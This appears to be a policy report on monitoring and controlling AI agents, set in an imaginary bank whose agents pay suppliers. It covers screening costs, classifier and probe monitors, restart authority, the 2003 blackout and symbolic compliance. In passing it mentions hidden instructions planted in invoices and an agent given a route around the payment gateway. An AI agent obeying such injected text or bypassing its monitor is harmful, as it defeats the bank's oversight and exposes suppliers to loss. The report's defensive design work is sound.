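The bank could use the same 10,000 reviews on actions that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose payments to new accounts and changes to supplier details make up 2% of its actions but include eight of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers who examined a random half of these 20,000 actions would find four harmful ones on an average day, compared with one every ten days if they sampled randomly from all actions.

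*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, and those in which the system has low confidence. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend dividing agents in a similar way, and complain that engineering budgets now determine what companies monitor.

Selecting by risk means that nobody examines the actions the designers considered safe. The bank's reviewers would never see the other two harmful actions. Before March 2026, few people at Meta would have classed an agent's post on an internal forum as high-risk.

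Randomly reviewing some of the actions the bank considers safe can reveal new faults while only slightly reducing the chance of finding known risks. If the bank moved 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews to these actions, the chance of finding at least one of the eight risky ones would fall from 99.6% to 99.2%. A new fault in 1% of the "safe" actions would almost certainly appear in the sample on its first day. But if the fault affected only two actions a day, reviewers would find an affected action about once every 16 months.

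Selection also works better with some agents than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, probably because the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. An operator choosing between two agents should compare how much review each needs, because a cheaper agent that needs a third more reviewing may cost more overall.

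### Screening everything cheaply

Software can examine every action if most of the examination is cheap. Using an AI judge as capable as the agent itself could double the cost of running the agent, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind. Two-stage screening avoids most of this cost, because the judge examines only what a light check has flagged. The cost per action is then:

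**cost of the light check + share flagged × cost of the judge**

Suppose the judge costs 1p per action, or £10,000 a day for all the bank's actions. A light check at a hundredth of that price costs £100 a day. If the judge then reviews only the 5% of actions that the light check flags, it adds £500, for a total of £600 a day. However, the monitor now catches a harmful action only if both stages do, so two stages that each catch 95% of harmful actions together catch about 90%.

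Anthropic has published measurements from a system of this kind, which blocks requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates how much computing power the original version's classifiers would need, based on the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. An operator could do the same with a sample of its own records.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the earlier version of its classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new version adds roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

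| Version | Computing cost, with the original at 100 |
|---|---|
| Original: separate checks on questions and answers | 100 |
| One stronger classifier that reads both together | 150 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 |

The probe needs almost no extra computing power, because it reuses calculations that the model has already made. In a month of real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, which matches Anthropic's rounded figure.

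Only part of the saving comes from using two stages, since newer models and better engineering alone made the larger classifier about three times cheaper. Anthropic's 1% figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would probably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. The system also looks only for a narrow set of dangerous subjects. A monitor that has to judge whether a payment makes commercial sense may need to send much more to its second stage.

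Kramár and colleagues at Google got similar results when they combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But an agent's records can be very long, and probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them. A bank that rents its model could use fixed rules or a small model of its own as the light check instead of a probe.

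The second stage can produce too many false alarms of its own. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers judged a set of answers, half of which were flawed. Giving them a detailed account of how each answer was reached cut their miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 answers, they caught seven more errors and raised 105 more false alarms, so the extra detail was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced the false alarm rate by up to 32 percentage points and took almost no extra resources.

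The trade-off would be far worse at the bank, where ten actions in a million are harmful. Raising the false-alarm rate by 21 percentage points would produce 210,000 more false alarms a day.

### How much people still read

AI developers already use software to reduce the number of alarms that reach people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's own figures on its internal agents. About 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time in August. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000. AI filters and summarises the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50.

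Reading all 100,000 flags at five minutes each would take around 280 full-time reviewers. Anthropic could afford that, but it would be a poor use of skilled staff if nearly all the flags were false. The arrangement depends on the filter's accuracy, though. If one in 1,000 of the discarded flags were real, Anthropic would miss 100 real problems a week, twice the number of flags its staff read. Reviewing a small random sample of the discarded flags would help it estimate how many real problems it misses.

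### Storing the records

Srikumar and Nguyen give no figures for the cost of recording every step an agent takes, but a rough calculation suggests that storage is not always the expensive part. If each of the bank's actions produced 100 kilobytes of records, six months of records would fill about 18,000 gigabytes. At an assumed 2p per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about £360 a month. If the agents also stored every document they read, the records might be 100 times larger and cost £36,000 a month. Searching and analysing the records would cost extra, as would protecting the personal information in them.

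Keeping the raw records is useful when a monitor fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off flag recording, so Anthropic had no list of suspicious exchanges to review.

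According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a post on a personal website, Anthropic had an AI model scan the logs it had kept, and people then examined 62 conversations that the model had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. Reading all 133 million exchanges at five minutes each would have taken about 11 million hours.

### The staff that authorities and evaluators have

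Few public bodies have many people who can do this work. The UK AI Security Institute is among the largest, with more than 100 technical staff, and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT (2026). If 100 of them spent all their time reviewing alarms, at 72 a day each, they could cover about seven banks like the imaginary bank. At the same rate, the six METR employees at Anthropic could handle less than half of one bank's alarms.

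Comparing account numbers would also waste these specialists' ability to find unknown weaknesses in a monitor. The bank needs reviewers who understand invoices, and it can train them much faster than anyone can train an AI researcher.

Funding for this work is easier to find than staff. Covering 100 banks would take about 2,300 employees, including cover for weekends and holidays, and at £60,000 each they would cost roughly £140 million a year. That is more than METR's $71 million in commitments, but Anthropic and Accenture have together promised an average of at least $400 million a year for embedded evaluation, so the AI industry could afford monitoring on this scale.

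Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations. Donations can support an investigation such as METR's study of Anthropic's research, which used about 11 weeks of company data, but they are a poor way to fund a service whose workload grows in proportion to customers' use of their agents.

### Which costs grow, and who can pay them

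| Cost | What makes it grow | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing alarms | Number of actions and the false-alarm rate | Operator |
| Automatic screening | Number and length of actions | Operator, directly or through the developer's prices |
| Storing records | Number of actions, detail and time kept | Operator |
| Handling complaints | Number of interventions | Operator |
| Designing and testing the monitor | Number of different systems and how often they change | Operator, or a supplier that sells to many operators |
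| Keeping one post staffed at all hours | Number of posts | Operator, or several small ones together |
| A regulator's experts | Variety of systems it supervises | The industry through a levy, or taxpayers |

If the bank's agents did ten times as much work, it would need 140 reviewers on duty, or 15 if it also cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%. An operator that expects its agents to do more each year therefore has to reduce its monitor's false-alarm rate at the same pace or keep hiring reviewers.

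The cost of handling complaints is easy to leave out of the budget. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If each appeal took a person five minutes, the appeals would have occupied about 30 reviewers full time for six months. The bank will also need staff to answer calls from suppliers whose payments it holds.

Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. A company whose agents perform 10,000 actions a day would get about ten alarms, which is less than an hour's work. But it would still need more than four employees to keep one person on duty at all times, so small firms have good reason to share a service.

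Operators should pay the costs that grow with activity, because they decide how much work their agents do, keep the savings, and can reduce alarms by removing permissions the agents don't need. The market access rule put these costs on brokers for similar reasons. If a regulator or independent body does the reviewing, it should charge per action rather than per alarm, because a fee per alarm would reward operators for making the monitor less sensitive. A fixed levy is better for costs that don't grow with activity.

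Regulators could check whether firms' spending on monitoring keeps up with the amount of work their agents do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how well they oversee their agents and how they allocate computing power. If the work done by a company's agents tripled in a year while its spending on monitoring stayed the same, a regulator should ask whether the monitor had become more precise or people had stopped reading its alarms.

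False alarms can harm people who never chose to use an agent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bank could hold hundreds of genuine payments a day, and suppliers would wait longer for their money if the bank had too few reviewers. If the bank had to compensate suppliers for each day's delay, it would have a direct financial reason to hire enough reviewers.

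## Dividing the work among the three

Stopping an agent, finding the fault and approving a restart are separate jobs, and whoever is best at one may be a poor choice for another. For example, an operator can pay for all its own reviewers and still let someone else decide when a suspended agent may restart.

### Seven jobs and four questions

The jobs are stopping the system immediately, investigating, setting limits, changing limits, permitting a restart, testing the monitor and publishing the results. For each job, whoever divides the work should ask four questions, in this order:

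1. How much time is there? Rule out anyone who cannot act within the time budget.
2. Who has the information? Prefer someone who already has it, because passing it on takes time and loses detail.
3. Who gains from a wrong decision? If the best-informed candidate would gain from one kind of mistake, let that candidate decide alone only in the other direction. A payments team that benefits from high limits can have the power to lower them but not to raise them.
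4. Who has legal authority? If the chosen candidate has none, obtain it by contract or statute before the system goes into use.

When the answers point to different candidates, splitting the job often helps. Someone far from the system can choose a rule without hurrying, which software close to the system can then apply in time.

### How the North American power grid divides the work

Relays disconnect a line or generator when a measurement such as current or voltage passes a preset limit. They act within seconds, often within a fraction of a second. Some relays shed load, meaning they cut off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest.

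People handle slower problems. Each utility's control room runs its own part of the grid, and a reliability coordinator watches a whole region and can order utilities to act.

| Time available | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds or less | Relays | Disconnect equipment or shed load at preset limits |
| Minutes | Control rooms and reliability coordinators | Move power to other lines, change generation or order load shedding |
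| Months or years | Standards bodies and regulators | Write standards, check compliance and impose penalties |

The standards come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that was called a council in 2003. One of its rules that year gave a control room 30 minutes after losing a line to readjust the grid so that it could survive another loss. This limit applied whether or not anything else had gone wrong yet.

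NERC was also drawing up a list of 16 functions, from balancing supply and demand to monitoring compliance, so that every part of the grid would have a named organisation responsible for each. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that NERC did not mind which organisation took on a function, as long as one did. NERC planned to certify organisations for the four most critical functions. An operator of AI agents could likewise list the jobs that need doing and look for any that nobody is responsible for.

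### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It began in the Ohio service area of a utility called FirstEnergy, whose operators had nearly two hours to prevent it.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14. The operators got no warning that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. At 14:41 the server running the software failed too, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers sent automatic pages to the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. By 15:08 the computer staff had restarted the first server and checked that its programs were running, but they did not ask the operators about the alarms, which were still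 frozen.

Three major lines failed at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41 after touching trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Others noticed that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 14:32 and 15:19 about an earlier brief fault on one of the lines, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem. The operator of a nuclear plant called three times. Until 15:42, no one in the control room told the computer staff that the screens did not seem to be updating. FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

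The reliability coordinator, Midwest ISO, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed, but it was overseeing 37 control areas with incomplete tools. It received a signal when the first line failed, but staff had to look up which line it referred to, and they did not discover the failure until that evening. FirstEnergy had also not signed the agreement that would have given Midwest ISO the necessary authority over it. The Task Force concluded that Midwest ISO should have issued orders anyway, though doubtful authority and poor information would have made that difficult.

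American Electric Power and its own coordinator, PJM, did recognise an overload on the third line. At 15:35 they began arranging to cut scheduled power sales, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. The line failed six minutes later. Later modelling suggested that the cuts would have made little difference anyway.

Shedding load would have been much faster. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost, could have averted the wider blackout if FirstEnergy had done it before 16:05:57. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for shedding load, and its operators did not try to do it manually. At 16:05:57 a relay registered the heavy load on another major line as a short circuit and disconnected the line. Lines then failed too quickly for anyone to stop the blackout from spreading. The relay was fast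 enough, but it had information about only one line and could not account for the overload that disconnecting it would cause on the others.

### What became mandatory

In 2003 NERC could not penalise a company that broke its standards. Its $13 million budget came from the regional councils, which collected dues from the companies NERC oversaw. The Task Force recommended mandatory standards, penalties and funding through a regulated charge on electricity transmission.

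Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC, the federal energy regulator, chose NERC to write and enforce them. The first 83 took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Companies must now keep trees a minimum distance from major lines. They must also obey a reliability coordinator's instructions unless that is physically impossible, unsafe or unlawful. Staff who receive a spoken instruction must repeat it back.

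Since 2018, utilities have also needed a separate program that warns control room staff if the alarm software fails. The electricity industry took 15 years to require this, although a bank could add something similar to its monitor in an afternoon.

### The seven jobs at the bank

The table applies the four questions to the imaginary bank whose agents pay its suppliers.

| Job | Time available | Who has the information | Who gains from a mistake | Who has legal authority | Who should do it |
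|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | None for a single payment; 20 minutes for a continuing fault | Gateway | Payments team, if agents keep running | Bank | Gateway; any employee on duty can also stop the agents |
| Investigation | Days | Bank and developer, each with part of it | Each, if the other takes the blame | Bank by contract; regulator by statute | Bank's security team; an independent body joins after serious incidents |
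| Setting limits | Months | Bank for its own payments; regulator for harm across firms | Bank, if limits are too high | Bank's board; regulator, if the law allows | Board, below any ceiling from the regulator |
| Changing limits | Minutes to lower; days to raise | Bank's risk staff | Payments team, if limits rise | Bank, up to the ceiling | Anyone on duty to lower; two people to raise, one from outside the payments team |
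| Permission to restart | Hours or days, while ordinary software pays routine bills | Bank and developer | Bank, if it restarts too early | Bank, or the regulator if it ordered the stop | A senior risk officer; the independent body must agree after a serious incident |
| Testing | Weeks | Whoever writes the tests | Bank and its suppliers, if tests are easy | Bank by contract; regulator by statute | Independent body |
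| Publication | Weeks | Bank and independent body | Bank, if it reveals too little | Regulator, or the body under its contract | Independent body for test results; regulator for warnings to other banks |

The bank keeps the jobs that need speed or its own records, but gives up sole control of those where it would gain most from a mistake. The independent body has no legal authority of its own, so its contract must give it the right to take part in an investigation and the right to refuse a restart, and must not let the bank cancel either right during an incident.

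The term "serious incident" needs a definition, or the bank will be tempted to call every incident minor. It might mean any loss above £100,000, any loss to a customer, or any case in which the monitor failed to raise an alarm.

### Rules for hand-overs

At FirstEnergy, the warnings about the servers reached staff who did not realise that the control room needed them. Every hand-over therefore needs a named recipient, a trigger, a set of data, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. The bank might begin with these:

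| Hand-over | Trigger | Data to send | Deadline | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor to gateway | Every minute | A signal that the monitor is working | 1 minute | Gateway refuses agents' payments and alerts staff |
| Gateway to reviewer | One held payment | Payment, invoice, supplier's record, agent's earlier steps, reason for the hold | 4 hours | Alert a second reviewer; cancel after a day and tell the supplier |
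| Gateway to duty manager | Unusual rise in errors or spending | Estimated loss, agents involved, examples | 10 minutes | Gateway suspends all agents |
| Bank to developer | Hidden instructions in an invoice, or a change in the agent's behaviour | Examples without personal data, model version, times | 4 hours | Affected agents stay suspended |
| Bank to regulator | Serious incident | Losses, likely cause, model involved, action so far | 1 day | Bank keeps its restrictions and calls a second named official |

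The duty manager's ten-minute deadline leaves time for detection and shutdown within the 20 minutes the bank allows. If the manager had half an hour to reply, losses would pass the board's £1 million limit before the reply was due.

Neither an automatic receipt nor "looking into it" should count as a reply. The recipient has to choose an action, such as releasing the payment or suspending the agent. Otherwise the sender may think someone is dealing with the problem when nobody is.

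The bank also has to keep information from getting lost when shifts change. FirstEnergy's operators kept separate handwritten logs, one operator worked across the hall from the others, and incoming staff got no systematic briefing. A shared electronic log would let a new duty manager see at once that three suppliers had already called about missing payments.

The Task Force also recommended defining normal, alert and emergency conditions, and each organisation's duties under them. At the bank, any employee could declare an alert, which might halve all spending limits and bring in a second reviewer. An emergency would stop the agents. People may hesitate to declare an emergency if they fear punishment for a false alarm. The Task Force wanted legal protection for grid operators who cut power to some customers under approved guidelines, and the bank could similarly promise not to discipline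 anyone who stops an agent in good faith.

### When orders conflict

Suppose the independent body tells the bank to suspend its agents, but the duty manager wants to keep them running. The simplest rule is to follow the more restrictive order until someone with authority over both settles the matter. In 2003, grid operators had a similar principle of "operating to the most conservative limit" when they did not fully understand conditions. But NERC's policies did not explain how neighbouring organisations should apply it together, and PJM and Midwest ISO had no joint procedure for when one noticed a problem in the other's area.

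This rule works for the bank because ordinary software can pay wages and routine bills while people argue. It would be dangerous where stopping the system is harmful, as with an AI system that balances a power grid. One person on each shift there should make the final decision, and everyone else should know who that person is.

Sometimes neither order is more restrictive. A data protection authority may tell the bank to delete personal information from its agents' records while a financial regulator wants the same records kept for an investigation. Reed and colleagues note that four British regulators have a forum for coordinating their digital work. An operator should still ask its regulators to settle foreseeable conflicts in advance, because a forum is unlikely to meet overnight to resolve an urgent one.

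### Who permits a restart

Pressure to restart a system grows the longer it is off. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020. Boeing repeatedly predicted an earlier return, and the grounding cost it billions of dollars. If Boeing had held the authority to restart flights, it would have had to weigh that cost against a risk to other people.

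A bank faces the same conflict on a smaller scale, so it should write down its restart conditions before anything goes wrong. Before a restart, staff should find the cause and repeat the original failure in a test to confirm that the repair works. The monitor should also catch a new forged invoice. The restart should then begin with a small share of the work.

When nobody can find the cause, the bank can still restart safely if it reduces the work enough. At 5% of normal volume, the fault that cost £50,000 a minute would cost about £2,500 a minute, if losses fall in proportion. Losses would then take 400 minutes to reach £1 million instead of 20, long enough for staff to notice the fault and stop the agents again.

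A restart can also be risky because it takes working functions offline. At about 15:42, FirstEnergy's computer staff and operators discussed a full restart of the control system. They decided against it, partly because they would have lost even more of their displays while the grid was precarious. A spare system would have given them a better option. The bank has a spare in its ordinary payment software, which also makes it easier for the risk officer to refuse an early restart.

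The independent body also needs a deadline for giving its agreement, because an indefinite delay would have the same effect as a refusal. After two working days without an answer, the bank might be allowed to run its agents at 5% of normal volume and ask the regulator to decide about the rest.

### Gaps between companies and countries

The developer can withdraw a faulty model, and the cloud host can switch off the computers it runs on. But the host usually does not know what the agents on those computers are doing, and the developer does not know which payments the bank can safely delay. Reed and colleagues add that some risks arise only from the way different companies' technologies interact. In such cases, each company could test its own part, find nothing wrong and close its investigation.

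The operator should lead in such cases by default, because it can stop the agents at its gateway without anyone's permission, but it needs its suppliers' help to find the cause. Britain's FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues expect AI providers to resist making promises about agents' behaviour because it is unpredictable. A bank may have more success asking for narrower terms, such as notice of model updates, a 24-hour staffed phone line, and a promise to keep the records and the model version for 90 days after an incident.

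National borders leave another gap. Power lines cross the border between the United States and Canada, so the Task Force wanted identical or compatible standards on both sides. According to FacilitiesNet, the two governments later set up a joint body on electric reliability. AI has no joint body with comparable powers. If a British bank uses an American model on servers in Ireland, the FCA can give orders to the bank much more easily than to the model's developer or the server operator. The means of stopping the agents should therefore be in Britain, at the bank or in the payment network, so that an emergency order does not depend on a foreign company's cooperation.

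### Whether more monitors make a system safer

Dividing the work adds people and equipment, which can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He identified three ways adding guards could backfire: common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode error disables several safeguards at once, as in the common-cause formula for built-in monitors. An extra safeguard can also cause a failure itself. A new guard at a nuclear plant, for example, might help a thief. In 1966, a metal plate added as a precaution to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. At the bank, suppose five organisations each have a 1% chance of employing someone who would release a forged payment. The chance that at least one of them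 employs such a person is about 4.9%, and if each organisation can release payments alone, one such person is enough for a forged payment to go through. If each organisation can only hold payments, a dishonest employee can do little more than delay them.

Shirking means doing less because you expect others to do the work. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people tasks like those in a chemical plant's control room, including checking a highly reliable automated process. Some worked alone and others with a partner. Those with a partner made significantly fewer checks, and the two partners together did not make significantly more than one person alone. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to have two reviewers do the same job. Gizmodo describes a later study in which people found fewer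 faults on circuit boards when they believed that a competent robot had already checked them. A bank's reviewers may react the same way to an AI judge.

Overcompensation happens when people take greater risks because they feel protected. The bank might raise its agents' spending limits after buying a second monitor, and so lose the added safety. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a simplified security system and found support for two of them, including common-mode errors. The simulation shows that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described, but not how likely they are to occur at a bank.

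More monitors also produce more false alarms. If three monitors each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless actions, the bank would get about 3,000 false alarms a day and need 42 reviewers on duty instead of 14.

The blackout is evidence both for and against dividing oversight. Several organisations were watching parts of the same grid, and none prevented the collapse. But the neighbouring utility and the nuclear plant noticed problems that FirstEnergy had missed. Their observations were useful because they came from separate equipment. NERC's rules already required FirstEnergy to correct unsafe conditions, but its operators had seen no alarms of their own and did not realise that the problems were on their system.

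An extra monitor is therefore worth having if it has its own task and either uses different information or answers to someone with different interests. For example, one reviewer could compare account numbers while another calls suppliers without knowing what the first decided. Before adding a monitor, the bank should name a failure that only the new monitor would catch. If the bank can't name one, it would do better to spend the money on its existing monitor.

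### A runtime layer governed from outside

Some proposals would combine a built-in monitor's speed with an outsider's independence. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a company cannot govern its own AI system, however capable its safeguards, just as a football team cannot referee its own match. Sawaf proposes that every message and action entering or leaving the system pass through a separate layer, which the company operating the AI could not produce, host or maintain. The layer would apply rules from public authorities while the system runs, and outsiders could inspect its decisions.

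The proposal addresses a weakness in most current arrangements, where outsiders have either access or independence but rarely enough of both. An external layer could hold a forged payment before it was sent, and the payments team could not raise the layer's limits at the end of the month.

Sawaf offers no empirical test and leaves the technical design to a later paper. He also does not settle who would run the layer, how they would get their authority or how countries would coordinate. These are large omissions for anyone deciding where to place a monitor, because a layer run by a regulator could suffer from political pressure, and one run by a private body could depend on the companies it serves. The proposal also excludes models that run locally or in isolated environments, so a bank could avoid the layer by running a model on its own computers.

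The layer would also pose practical difficulties. It would need the bank's supplier records to recognise a changed account number, and it would be an attractive target for thieves. If it were down 0.1% of the time, payments would stop for about 43 minutes a month, and if 40 banks shared a single layer, payments would stop at all of them at once.

Sawaf is right that a company's interests can distort its judgement, but the company could still host the equipment. Utilities own many of the relays on the power grid but must follow standards they cannot change alone. Similarly, the bank could run the gateway on its own servers while an independent body held one of the two digital keys needed to loosen the gateway's rules. Bank staff could tighten the rules or stop the agents without that key, and the supplier records would stay at the bank.

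This would not meet Sawaf's requirement that someone else host the layer. Because the bank controls the servers, it could also give an agent a route to the payment system that bypasses the gateway. To detect this, the independent body would need to check the payment network's records for payments missing from the gateway's.

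## Testing whether the oversight works or is only symbolic

Comparing the gateway's records with the payment network's tests what the monitor does. A board or regulator more often sees a written policy, a named overseer and a dashboard. All of these can exist without stopping a single wrong payment, and oversight that has no effect on what the system does is symbolic.

### How oversight becomes symbolic

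The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to decide how to comply. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) explains how women and minorities can remain under-represented, especially in senior jobs, even though nearly all companies now have an anti-discrimination policy.

The process starts with a vague duty. Managers, lawyers and consultants have to work out what it means in practice, and they tend to choose structures that are easy to set up and show to a visitor, such as a complaints office or a training course. Other companies copy these structures until they look like the normal way to obey the law. Eventually judges and regulators accept them as proof of compliance and stop asking whether they work, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

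*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined every fiftieth federal court opinion on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999, 1,024 in all. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fairness without seriously examining whether it worked. In one case where the judge had done so, the employer's policy told a worker to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

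Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way, even after the researchers allowed for the type of claim, the judge's politics and other factors. This doesn't prove that the deference caused the wins, since some employers with formal policies may also have treated their staff better. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same opinions, found that deference grew over the period and was most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A regulator would find it just as hard to observe whether a reviewer really thought about an alarm, so it may settle for evidence that the reviewer exists.

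The law professor Kimberly Krawiec, commenting on Edelman's book, identified three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. AI oversight meets all three. The EU AI Act requires human oversight to be "effective" but sets no measure of effectiveness, operators rarely publish how many harmful actions their monitors miss, and many firms sell advice on compliance.

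### The form it takes in each placement

| Placement | What a visitor sees | Why it may have no effect | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in monitor | A gateway with a spending limit | The limit is too high for any likely fault to reach | The largest loss that would not trigger it |
| Regulator | Regular reports from the bank | Supervisors file them, or note a problem and take no action | The last five serious problems and what the bank changed |
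| Independent body | A critical assessment by respected experts | The bank can ignore it | A decision the bank reversed because of the body |

If the imaginary bank's agents normally pay out £5 million a day and the daily limit is £50 million, a fault that doubled their spending would cost an extra £5 million a day without reaching the limit. The limit would still appear on the dashboard, so an inspector who checked only that it existed would be satisfied.

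Oversight by a regulator or an independent body is usually weakest after someone finds a problem. Supervisors had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. An independent evaluator's report can have as little effect if nobody at the company has to respond to it.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a vague duty can produce documents that reveal little about whether software is fair. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law requires an annual check rather than a monitor, but it offers evidence about employers, independent auditors and a regulator because it gives duties to all three.

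The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. If two companies used identical software, one could escape the law by saying that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no public report broke the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition.

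An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to hide it. The fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the audits the team could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 16% of the reports, auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records. Some of the test data consisted of scores from a random number generator, which could not show how the tool treated anyone.

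The audits compare groups by an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the missing data could change the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. If all 50 were women it selected, women's selection rate is about 1.27 times men's.

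Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits. In the extreme case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could have been below 0.8.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to change anything after a bad result, so the 53% of audits with at least one reported ratio below 0.8 had no automatic consequence. Other discrimination laws still apply, but someone would have to bring a case.

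The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department missed 16 of them.

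The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of calls and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

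### What people can do as overseers

Many laws rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official click "approve". Fourteen stress the official's discretion to disagree with the system. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

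Green then compared the policies with research on how people behave and concluded that most of the evidence was against the policies. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Frequent disagreement with a system doesn't prove good oversight either. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, but their overrides tended to increase detention and were often harsher on Black defendants.

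Green did not choose the 41 documents at random, and some evidence goes against Green's conclusion. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. The policies also mostly concern predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which the overseer cannot check at the time. By contrast, a bank employee can check an account number in a minute by phoning the supplier.

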